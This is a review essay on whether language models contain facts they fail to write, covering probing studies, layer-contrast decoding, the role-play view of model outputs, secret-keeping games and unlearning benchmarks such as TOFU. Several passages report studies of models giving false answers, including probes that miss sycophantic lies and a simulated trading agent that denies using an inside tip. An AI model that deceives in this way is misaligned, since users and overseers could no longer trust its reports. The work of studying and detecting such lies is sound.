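For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. The share was 7.2% of all questions under a stricter definition, which also required the correct answer to have a probability below 1%. Chance is unlikely to explain most of these cases, because the paper's counts for the spouse questions average more than 200 different answers per question, and a random ranking would rarely put the correct one first.

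However, some of the missing answers may be rare rather than impossible to sample. By the 95% bound that Scholten and colleagues use, an answer that never appears in a thousand draws could still have a probability as high as 0.3%.

### Choosing among the samples

If a probe recognises correct answers, it should also be able to pick them out of a pile of samples. Gekhman and colleagues compared several ways of choosing one final answer per question. These are the averages for the three models:

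| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Same, with the known answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect selection from the samples | 44.3% |

The probe reaches 23.7% accuracy, only 2.5 percentage points above greedy decoding, though this is a 12% relative improvement. Adding the known answer to the candidates raises accuracy by another 8.3 points, mostly on questions where the model never wrote the right answer but the probe picks it once it is included. This isn't a usable method for answering questions, because it requires already having the answer.

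Perfect selection would have found a correct sample for 44.3% of the questions. The probe chose a correct sample for only about half of these and missed the correct answer in the rest, which made up roughly 21% of all questions. That is more than twice the share for which the probe identified a correct answer that the samples lacked. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have reached some of the missed answers by guessing, in which case there was no knowledge for the probe to detect. But the probe may also have missed facts that the model contains.

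Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained least from the probe, rising from 22.7% to 23.7%. Llama had the smallest gap and rose from 22.1% to 25.4%. K counts every pair of answers, whereas choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first, so a probe can greatly improve the ranking without often changing the top answer.

### Why the right answer might go unwritten

Azaria and Mitchell point out that because a model writes one token at a time, it can produce a statement that its own activations indicate is false. They give the example "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger." The town is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so the right country no longer fits once the model has written "the republic of". Writing token by token explains errors in full sentences better than errors in the short names that Gekhman and colleagues asked for.

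For short answers, the first token is more useful to examine. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions each. When the right first token did not rank first at the output, they checked whether they could read that token from the middle layers. They counted a token as readable if it scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind.

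A trained probe could read the right token in 27% to 31% of these failures. A control probe with randomly assigned labels did so in 10% to 15%, about the rate expected from picking one token out of nine at random. The middle layers therefore carry information about the right answer in some failures. But Ruscio and Thompson also used two other reading methods, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures. Because which facts count as hidden depends heavily on the method, they describe what a given method can decode and avoid calling it knowledge.

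They then changed the activations at the last layer, raising the support for the right token to its typical level in the model's successful answers. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of the failures, compared with less than 1% for random changes of the same size. The complete answer was correct in only 31% to 38%. The change requires knowing the right token in advance, so it cannot be used to find answers.

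A fact that a probe can read from the middle of a model is not necessarily close to appearing in its text. Ruscio and Thompson compared failures in which the right token trailed by about the same amount. Those with a readable answer recovered less often than the others in all eight models, although the difference was clear in only five. If readable answers had only narrowly missed being written, they should have been the easiest to recover.

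### Decoding from the inner layers

Several decoding rules are meant to bring such information into the text. The best known is DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which token the model would pick if it stopped there.

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge enters in the later layers. It therefore favours tokens whose probability has grown most between an earlier layer and the last one. At each step, it picks the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the last layer's and scores each token v as

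score(v) = log(q_last(v) / q_early(v)),

where q is the token's probability at each layer. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Because a tiny probability can also grow many times over, DoLa first excludes every token whose last-layer probability is less than a fraction α of the highest, usually 0.1.

Suppose the question is about the capital of Australia. The last layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4, and the earlier layer gives them 0.3 and 0.05. The probability of "Sydney" has grown by a factor of 1.67 and that of "Canberra" by a factor of 8. If no other token passes the filter, DoLa gives "Canberra" a probability of 8 / (8 + 1.67), or 0.83, so greedy decoding would write the right answer.

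The method has not worked well on other models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) re-tested it on ten models using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. When the task was to choose the right answer from a list, the 7-billion-parameter model from the first Llama family improved from 26% to 32%, and Pythia improved from 23% to 26%. Five models did not change, and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. Chuang and colleagues had reported results only for the first Llama family, and Da Silva and colleagues found that a mistake in computing some of the scores had exaggerated those gains.

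They suggest that the underlying assumption is wrong. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low through the early layers and then rose at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an early one does little to show which answer is true. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, DoLa often picks the earliest layer available, where the distribution gives no useful information, and so fails to correct errors from greedy decoding. *PruneCD* instead removes eight middle layers and compares the full model with the shortened one.

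*LayerCake* (2025) proposes another way to contrast layers, and *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) changes how DoLa chooses the earlier layer. A survey, *Beyond Tokens* (2026), still traces DoLa to the observation that factual knowledge sits in specific layers, which Da Silva and colleagues dispute. DoLa itself is weak evidence for hidden knowledge because it helps some models and harms others. Its filter also restricts it to answers that are already fairly probable, and will often exclude a token needed for an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples.

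### What a probe may be reading

A probe finds whatever pattern in the activations best separates its training examples, which may be how plausible an answer looks rather than the fact itself. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "yes" whenever it was asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did, so the model was right 50.0% of the time, while a probe on its activations was right 89.8% of the time. But much of the probe's signal came from the conclusions themselves, some of which sounded plausible without the premises. Only part of the signal depended on the premises, as it would have to if the model were checking whether the conclusion followed.

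The probe may instead detect whether the model is recalling something, true or not. Cheang, Chan and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). His name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, which can lead a model to write correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there. They collected wrong answers from Llama-3-8B and blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer. If this strongly changed the output, they attributed the error to a learned association. They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error.

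Cheang and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. AUROC resembles K but compares answers to different questions, and guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached 0.91 to 0.93 on errors without a strong association, but only 0.58 to 0.69 on errors that came from one. Errors that come from a strong association also occur mostly with well-known subjects, which people probably ask about most. The researchers conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is using something it has learned, whether or not the result is true.

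The Gekhman study is partly protected against both problems. The models themselves produced its wrong answers, so most were at least plausible to them, and its probe had to rank answers to a single question. The probe could not simply have copied the model's probabilities, because it ranked some answers first even though they never appeared and had very low probabilities. It could have learned which record labels are usually right, but the gap also appeared for questions about spouses, where this would hardly help because almost every question has a different answer.

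Even with these safeguards, the probe may measure only how strongly an answer is associated with the subject. The true answer usually has a strong association, so such a probe would rank many pairs correctly even if the activations did not encode which answer is true. As a negative control, researchers could add a strongly associated false answer that the model had also never written, such as the spouse of a close colleague, and count how often the probe ranked it first.

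### Whether probes generalise

If a probe detects truth in general, it should work on tasks it was not trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but rarely better than a simple score based on output probabilities. The probes that beat this score were trained and tested on tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have separate signals of truth for different skills.

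Later results mostly fit this pattern. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transfer among three sets of factual questions but generally fail on new tasks. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes transfer well between factual statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives more support to a general signal. It found that on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

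The biggest failures occur when a model says something false for a reason, such as to please the user. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than those in the Gekhman study. Probes for any of five types of truth worked on the other four but missed these sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one, so a more general signal exists, although probes trained on ordinary data may not find it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that a probe trained on bare statements can perform poorly on chat conversations, and attributes the differences between eight earlier probes mainly to their training data.

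Probes' poor transfer to other tasks weakens the case for hidden factual knowledge only a little, because Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four kinds of question, and probes transfer best on factual questions. However, poor transfer is evidence against treating a probe as a general way to detect what a model believes.

### Recognising and producing an answer

People often recognise a name they could not have recalled, which is why a multiple-choice test is easier than one with blanks. A sceptic can say that the 9% result shows only recognition, because the model's activations respond to the true answer once someone supplies it, but the model had no way to produce it. Gekhman and colleagues compare these cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and they count recognition as knowledge.

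The difference between recognising and producing an answer does not fully explain the gap between a model's activations and its outputs. P(True) is also a recognition test, and the probe did better than P(True) in every combination of model and question type. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) supports this, since probes chose the right option more often than the model did, even though the model saw all the options.

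The comparison with P(True) slightly favoured the probe, though. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions with labelled answers and picked its best layer, while P(True) used a single prompt and no training. By definition, hidden knowledge must exceed what every external score shows, but the study tried only three, and a better prompt might close some of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues also tried only one simple internal score. They say that one is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists, though a better probe might find more of it.

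Cost limited the study in two other ways. The definition averages over all phrasings of a question, but the researchers used only one. Some of the missing answers might have appeared under another phrasing, which would make them failures of recall. The researchers also used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gap was four times as large for Gemma as for Llama, a model of similar size, so these results give little basis for predicting the gap in much larger models.

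## The view that continuations follow a role or a text pattern

A language model learns to predict text, and the most likely text after a prompt isn't always true. People write fiction, sales pitches and honest mistakes, and a good predictor has to predict all of these. Some researchers therefore treat a continuation as evidence of what text usually follows such a prompt, which may differ from the facts the model contains.

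### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot plays the first role, and the user gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last message, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Someone who had thought of an object would name the same one every time. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never settled on an object and only wrote each reply to fit the ones before it.

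*Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) later measured this with a version of the game, built for physics students, that lets them go back and ask the same question again. In one game with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the object was man-made and the next question was whether it was relatively small. The model answered yes in 14 of 16 tries and no in the other two. The game that followed a yes ended with a lamp, and the one that followed a no ended with a car.

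Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. An honest player who has chosen a number x says yes only when the question names x, so

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(x = 1) + … + P(x = 10) = 1.

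For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was 0.05 or less, so they denied nearly every number. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, close to the correct total of 1, mostly because it said yes to seven about 60% of the time. But its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the result for ten numbers was probably a coincidence. Even a sum of exactly 1 would not prove that a model had chosen a number, since a model that said yes to each of the ten numbers with probability 0.1 would also have a sum of 1.

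A second experiment by Huang and colleagues is weaker evidence. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. It still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 when the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings. Most of the contradictions therefore probably had some other cause.

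Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly pick one of ten numbers or objects and answer questions about it. After every turn, they asked the model in a copy of the conversation which one it had picked. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Seed-1.6 changed their answer at least once in 94% to 100% of games, mostly at a temperature of zero. Luo and colleagues interpret this as an unstable internal belief.

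Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, replies that there was no belief to change. A model's state depends only on its weights and the text so far, so two runs with identical text cannot contain different secrets. Shkolnikov told two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, they spread their answers across the ten options. They kept the secret reliably when the prompt stated it, giving that option about 99.9% of the probability, with almost no change from turn to turn.

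*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a proof. If the visible conversation fits two secret words and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains, the rules require a different reply for each word. A model that sees only the conversation has the same reply probabilities in both cases, so it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly in both.

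They also tested four open models in 50 games of Hangman each. After four turns they split the game into copies, asked for the word in one copy, and asked about a different candidate word in each of the others. In 2% to 12% of games, the model confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. The share rose to between 82% and 98% when the models could keep their hidden reasoning from earlier turns, which chat software normally discards. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) also had three models write down their chosen object at every turn. None of the models then denied every candidate in ordinary games.

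These results are strong evidence that a chat model without hidden notes does not choose a secret and keep it. They are much weaker evidence about facts, because facts learned in training are in the weights, which are the same in every run, whereas a secret has to be new in each game. The Hangman proof allows for this difference, since a model whose weights always favoured the word "jazz" could play every game with that word and never contradict itself.

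A model can also settle on an answer before writing it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, uses a method that finds, for each word, the activation pattern that makes a model more likely to write that word later. In one experiment, Claude had to think of a sport silently and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active before Claude answered, and when the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude named rugby. This result is compatible with Shkolnikov's argument, because the same pattern would be active in every run with the same text. An answer that a model settles on early can still be wrong. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) describes eight cases in which a model settled on a wrong answer, on average 18.6 tokens before writing it.

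### One model, many authors

The secret object stands for the author of a text. Shanahan and colleagues argue that many characters are compatible with the text at any point in a conversation, and that each new sentence rules some of them out. The model therefore doesn't commit to one character at the start. They take this idea from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, which calls a language model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra.

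One can write the idea as a formula. If a stands for a kind of author, the probability of a continuation y after a prompt x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(a | x) × P(y | x, a).

The prompt determines how likely each kind of author is, and sampling in effect picks one of them. Suppose that after a plain question, 60% of the probability belongs to careful authors, who give the true answer 95% of the time, and 40% to mistaken authors, who give it 10% of the time. The probability of the true answer is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61. If the prompt contains several popular myths, the share of careful authors might drop to 5%, and the probability of the true answer would fall to 0.14. In both cases, the model has the same information about how a careful author would answer.

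The sampled text also changes the shares. If the model answers the plain question falsely, the share of mistaken authors rises from 40% to 0.36/0.39, or 92%, and further errors become likely. The formula describes the model's behaviour but does not imply that the model contains a list of authors.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Janus' Simulators* retells an anecdote from the essay. A user asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. On the simulator account, the model continued the first prompt as an ordinary text about the question and the second as a text by an expert. One anecdote is weak evidence, since a second sample from the first prompt might also have been better.

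### False answers from a model that has the fact

The simulator account predicts that a prompt in the voice of a mistaken writer will produce mistakes even if the model contains the right answer. Burns and colleagues came close to testing this directly when they used a prompt full of wrong answers. The prompt made one model's answers less accurate, but the model's activations still contained the information that a probe used.

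Shkolnikov's experiments with a fictional trader show a similar effect with a dishonest role. The prompt said that Alpha, an automated trading system, had received an inside tip and traded on it, and then asked whether non-public information had reached Alpha. The models therefore had the information they needed to answer correctly. When Alpha's manager did not know about the tip, the preference for the false answer "No" was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than when she did. The effect depended heavily on the wording, ranging from 8 to 59 points for Gemma and from 1 to 25 for Qwen. Telling Alpha to present the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving it only a motive to hide the tip.

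Both experiments show that a model can produce a false continuation even when it has the correct information. But the trading prompts contained the fact, so they cannot show how strongly a role suppresses facts a model has to recall from its weights.

### Falsehoods learned from people

Training text can make a false answer likely even when the prompt sets up no unusual role. TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, tests for this with 817 questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, although they did better on similar questions without a popular misconception. This suggests they had learned the misconceptions along with the facts.

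The best result came from GPT-3 with a prompt about a careful professor who avoids common myths and declines to comment when unsure. This fits the role view, although some of the gain may have come from declining to answer. In the tests by Da Silva and colleagues, the 2024 model Qwen 2 72B still chose a wrong answer more than half the time under ordinary decoding. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a high score from a current model could partly reflect memorised answers.

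Changing the role a model plays cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. When asked for the current champions, it names France, the 2018 winners, as a well-informed person would have done in 2018. Prompting the model to answer as an expert would produce the same answer.

One proposed way to find out why an answer is false is to resample it, as in SelfCheckGPT. Made-up answers vary between samples, while wrong information in the weights gives mostly the same answer. A model playing a deceiver may also give the same answer each time, but that answer should change with what the listener already knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age only to a buyer who doesn't know it.

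Resampling alone cannot show whether a model has learned wrong information or is following an ordinary role that favours a myth, because both can produce the same false answer every time. Changing the role can help, because if the model gives the true answer when the prompt calls for a careful expert, it had probably learned both the fact and the myth.

### Whether "know" is the right word

If a model's answers depend on the role, it is unclear whether the model knows anything. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models.

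| Definition | What it requires of a model |
|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | The claim is true, and the model is confident in it, in everything that follows from it and in nothing that contradicts it |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, the model is confident in it, and the model or an analysis of its workings can supply a reason |
| Knowledge as a basic concept | The claim is in the model's store of knowledge, and no further analysis is possible |
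| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, and the model is confident in it only because it aims at the truth |
| Successful prediction | The model is confident in the claim, which probably leads it to other relevant and true claims |

They define confidence as a strong preference for the claim over its alternatives. They point out that most tests of factual knowledge require much less than these definitions. A model passes a cloze test if it completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", even if it would complete a rewording of the same sentence with "Hamburg". Under the first definition, a model that knows which city a footballer plays for should also get the related facts right.

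The role view is the biggest problem for the virtue definition. If a model writes "Paris" because a helpful assistant would, its answer is right, but its aim, if it has one, is to continue the text. The first definition does not specify which prompt counts, though a model can be confident in a claim after one prompt and in its opposite after another. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups preferred different definitions.

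Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot has no literal beliefs, so it can neither make an honest mistake nor lie. It can only play a character who does, and in their words, "it is role-play all the way down". They still allow everyday words such as "knows" for the character. Shanahan's later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), notes that the role-play framing lets people use such language "with a degree of impunity". For example, people can say that the assistant character knows the capital of France, just as they can say that Sherlock Holmes knows chemistry.

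This scepticism leaves most of the practical question open, because one can ask which facts a model's weights contain without deciding whether the model knows them. Shanahan and colleagues themselves write of incorrect information "encoded in its weights", and correct information could be encoded there too.

### Answers that survive a change of role

Some answers hardly depend on the role, and this is the best reply to the role view. Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital when it writes as an assistant, a novelist, a crossword setter and a tourist, across many seeds and wordings. A fact stored in the weights explains all of these answers, which no single role can do. Tufino makes a related point about physics exercises, which allow so few acceptable continuations that resampling usually gives the same solution.

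However, a model can also keep giving the same answer out of habit. *Forty Questions* (2026) used one-word choices, such as naming a mammal, a bird or a dessert, to identify which of 94 models had written a set of answers. With 25 questions, it was right 96% to 98% of the time. These questions have no correct answer, so the stable preferences do not reflect facts. On factual questions, a model that tends to answer "seven" will be right by luck whenever the answer is seven, so researchers also need to ask similar questions with other answers.

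The roles may also differ less than they seem. Shanahan and colleagues, writing about base models, said that further training might blur the line between the simulator and its characters. The Anthropic paper gives some support for this. After chat training, Claude's activations began to include the assistant's own reactions, and they marked the text as fictional when Claude played another character. If the assistant remains active behind every other character, matching answers from a novelist and a tourist may be closer to two answers from the same role.

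The reply also fails when a role calls for a false answer. A model that predicts text well should write "Sydney" for a character who has Australia's capital wrong, even if its weights firmly encode "Canberra". Requiring the right answer in every voice would treat good imitation as a lack of knowledge. Researchers can limit the test to voices that would try to answer correctly, but a failure there still doesn't show that the fact is missing, because another wording might have produced it.

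## Whether a rare correct continuation is knowledge or a guess

A model that fails to write a fact may still have learned it, and a model that writes one may only have guessed. If a question has N equally likely answers and a model picks among them at random, the chance that k draws include the right one is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^k.

| Possible answers | 1 draw | 10 draws | 128 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
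| 100 | 1% | 10% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 12% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.6% |

A correct sample therefore means little unless one knows how many answers were possible, and it means less the more draws it took to find. With a hundred possible answers, a correct answer on the first draw can raise the odds that the model knows the fact by a factor of up to 100. A correct answer among 128 draws can raise them by a factor of 1.4 at most, because a model that was guessing would probably have produced one too.

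In practice, a model's guesses are not equally likely, so the number of possible answers is hard to count. A model guessing a novelist's genre will favour common genres, and the novelist's name may suggest a country of birth. A negative control removes the need to count. The control for memorised passages was a book published after the model's training, and for facts it can be a model that was not trained on them.

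### Invented authors

Research on unlearning provides such models. Unlearning trains a model to forget given facts, usually to protect privacy or copyright. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never learned them. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test with 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each one. Researchers train a model on all 200 authors and then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, they train another copy of the model only on the authors that the first model should remember.

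In a first version of the data, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues then set each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, which made the authors more varied and presumably made their details harder to guess.

They measure what a model has learned with the truth ratio, which compares a reworded correct answer, a, with five false answers, w, in the same form:

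R = (average of P(w | question)^(1/|w|) over the false answers) / P(a | question)^(1/|a|),

where |a| and |w| are lengths in tokens. For an author of historical fiction, one false answer says that she writes romance. If the false answers have an average per-token probability of 0.4 and the correct one has 0.5, R is 0.8. A model that knows the facts should have lower ratios than one that doesn't. Maini and colleagues compare the ratios of the unlearned model with those of the model that never saw the facts, and count unlearning as successful if a statistical test cannot tell the two sets apart. A perfect result on this test is a model that guesses as well as the control.

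### What repeated sampling finds

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Leak@k* that unlearning only seems to work because most tests use greedy decoding. They trained a small chat model, Llama-3.2-1B, to forget 20 of the TOFU authors, then drew 200 samples for each of the 400 questions about them. A second model judged whether each sample implied the reference answer. With this yes-or-no scoring, leak@k equals pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over the questions.

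One of the unlearning methods they tested comes from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), or NPO. It trains the model to reduce

loss = (2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. The loss approaches zero as r does, so the training mostly stops pushing once an answer has become much less likely than before.

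These are the scores under plain sampling:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Unlearned with GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| **Never saw the facts** | **0.169** | **0.380** | **0.508** | **0.622** |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
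| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| Unlearned with PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.096 | 0.149 |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

The score of the model that was never trained on the facts also rises, from 0.169 to 0.622, as one should expect from guessing. Reisizadeh and colleagues take the rising scores as evidence that forgotten knowledge resurfaces, but only the excess over this control can count as evidence of knowledge.

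For NPO, the excess at 128 samples is 0.123, about a sixth of its score. With 400 questions, that is nearly four standard errors, so NPO probably left some knowledge behind, although another training run might give a somewhat different excess. The model trained on the facts has an excess of 0.264, so by this measure NPO removed about half of what sampling could detect. The leak rate of 74.5% alone would suggest that NPO left much more behind.

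Some questions must be easy for the control to guess and others very hard. If it had a 16.9% chance on every question, eight samples would include a correct answer 77% of the time, but they do so only 38% of the time. One question is how an author classifies themselves "in regard to gender identity", and the reference answer is that the author is part of the LGBTQ+ community. Another is what comes next in an author's career, and the reference answer is that the author continues to experiment. A harder question is the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date. Even the best of the control's 128 samples at a temperature of 0.2 gave Amos Golan, while the reference answer is Moshe Ben-David.

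The control had also learned from 180 other authors what TOFU answers tend to look like, which may have helped it guess. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) counts an answer to a TOFU question as a leak only if it contains information that can't be inferred from the question. This removes some easy guesses, but a lucky guess at a parent's job would still count as a leak.

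### Scores below the control

Four of the unlearned models score below the control at 128 samples. LoUK's score there is too close to the control's for the difference to matter, but its single-sample score is less than a third of the control's. A model that had simply lost the facts should guess about as well as one that never had them, so losing the facts doesn't by itself explain these scores.

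PMC may have damaged the model's general performance. The method trains a model on its own answers, which a preference model selects. On questions about authors the model was meant to retain, the PMC model was right in 23.5% of samples, compared with 38.2% for the control.

The other possibility is that the training taught the model to avoid the right answers. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), the source of LoUK, calls a related effect "excessive unlearning". In some of its TOFU experiments, a model became as similar to the control as the test could measure, then grew less similar with further unlearning.

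RULE, the solution Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, seems especially likely to have this effect. It repeatedly samples answers to the questions, picks out those the scorer marks as correct, and trains the model against them, which penalises lucky guesses along with remembered facts. Reisizadeh and colleagues present its score of 0.041, reached without a loss on the remaining authors, as a success. But by the standard of TOFU, a model that is right this much less often than a guesser has not reached the goal.

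A model can even reveal the correct answer by never giving it. Suppose there are ten possible genres, and in 128 samples a model names nine of them about equally often but never the tenth. Random guessing would miss a given genre in all 128 samples only about once in 700,000 runs, so the missing genre is probably the correct one. Vague or evasive replies would also score low, but they wouldn't reveal the answer. Telling the two cases apart requires reading the model's wrong answers.

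### Errors in the scoring

Repeated sampling magnifies scoring errors as well as lucky guesses. If a scorer accepted one wrong answer in a hundred at random, a question that the model never answered correctly would count as leaked 72% of the time after 128 samples. An error rate of 0.76% could produce the control's entire score of 0.622, but would add less than one percentage point to the control's single-sample score of 16.9%. The single-sample scores are therefore much more trustworthy than the 128-sample scores, unless the scorer makes far more errors than this.

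False acceptances raise the rows with low scores more than those with high scores, because a model that already has a correct sample for most questions has little left to gain. They would therefore hide part of the difference between a model that knows the facts and one that doesn't.

It is unclear how common such errors were. Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got closely matching results, so large errors specific to one scorer are unlikely. But both automatic judges could share a weakness, such as accepting vague answers. The control's greedy answers also scored 8.3%, half the score of its random samples. If the control were guessing with accurate probabilities, its most probable answer should do at least as well as a random one. One explanation is that the random samples make more claims, which gives the scorer more to accept.

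The entailment scorer at least avoids the worst problem with simple word overlap, which gives a wrong answer credit for repeating the rest of the sentence. If a model writes that Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes fantasy when the answer is historical fiction, the word overlap score is 0.8 out of 1, while the entailment score is 0.

Another weakness of the experiment is its model, which was right in only 28.8% of single samples even after training on the facts. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) also reports that models with 1 billion parameters do poorly on TOFU, even after training on it, and that they often forget too much. A larger model that had learned the facts well might be easier to distinguish from its control.

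### Facts that appear only in samples

For most facts, there is no control model that never saw the fact, since nobody retrains a large model to leave out one fact. But one can test whether rare correct samples predict how the model later behaves on the same facts. If the samples are luck, the model should later treat those facts like the ones it never gets right.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts in a way that allows this comparison. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, tens of thousands of questions about people, places and works. They put each question in ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5.

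They then trained copies of the model on questions that shared no subjects or answers with the test questions, and repeated the test on those copies. The last column gives the range of results across five sets of training questions and two training lengths.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Any | 24% | 56–99% |
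| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Any | 23% | 37–70% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% | 7–17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% | 0.4–3% |

The weakly known facts did better than the unknown ones in every case, so the rare correct samples were not pure noise. But the weakly known facts were much closer to the unknown facts than to the others. Gekhman and colleagues assume that a model must have some association with a fact if it sometimes gives the right answer, but a model that is guessing can also sometimes be right. One of their examples of a weakly known fact is that Scott McGrew is a journalist. The greedy answers included film director and actor, and the samples included musician and journalist. There are so few common occupations that 160 samples could easily include the right one by chance.

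Their counts by question type let us check this. The table covers only the facts that greedy decoding never got right and gives the share with at least one correct sample.

| Question | Facts never correct under greedy decoding | Correct in at least one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is it located in? | 875 | 58% |
| What type of music do they play? | 3,870 | 49% |
| What is its capital? | 1,021 | 44% |
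| Which music label represents them? | 5,674 | 33% |
| Where were they born? | 5,668 | 26% |
| Who are they married to? | 4,344 | 25% |

Questions about countries and types of music, which have the fewest plausible answers, have the highest rates, as one would expect if many of the hits were guesses. But guessing doesn't explain the correct spouses well, because hardly any two people have the same spouse. The scoring was also strict and counted only exact matches with the reference answer. When the researchers checked 100 rejected answers by hand, 90 were really wrong and most of the others were rewordings of the correct answer. Naming the correct spouse in one sample is therefore fairly good evidence that the model has learned something about the couple, while naming the correct country may not be evidence of knowledge.

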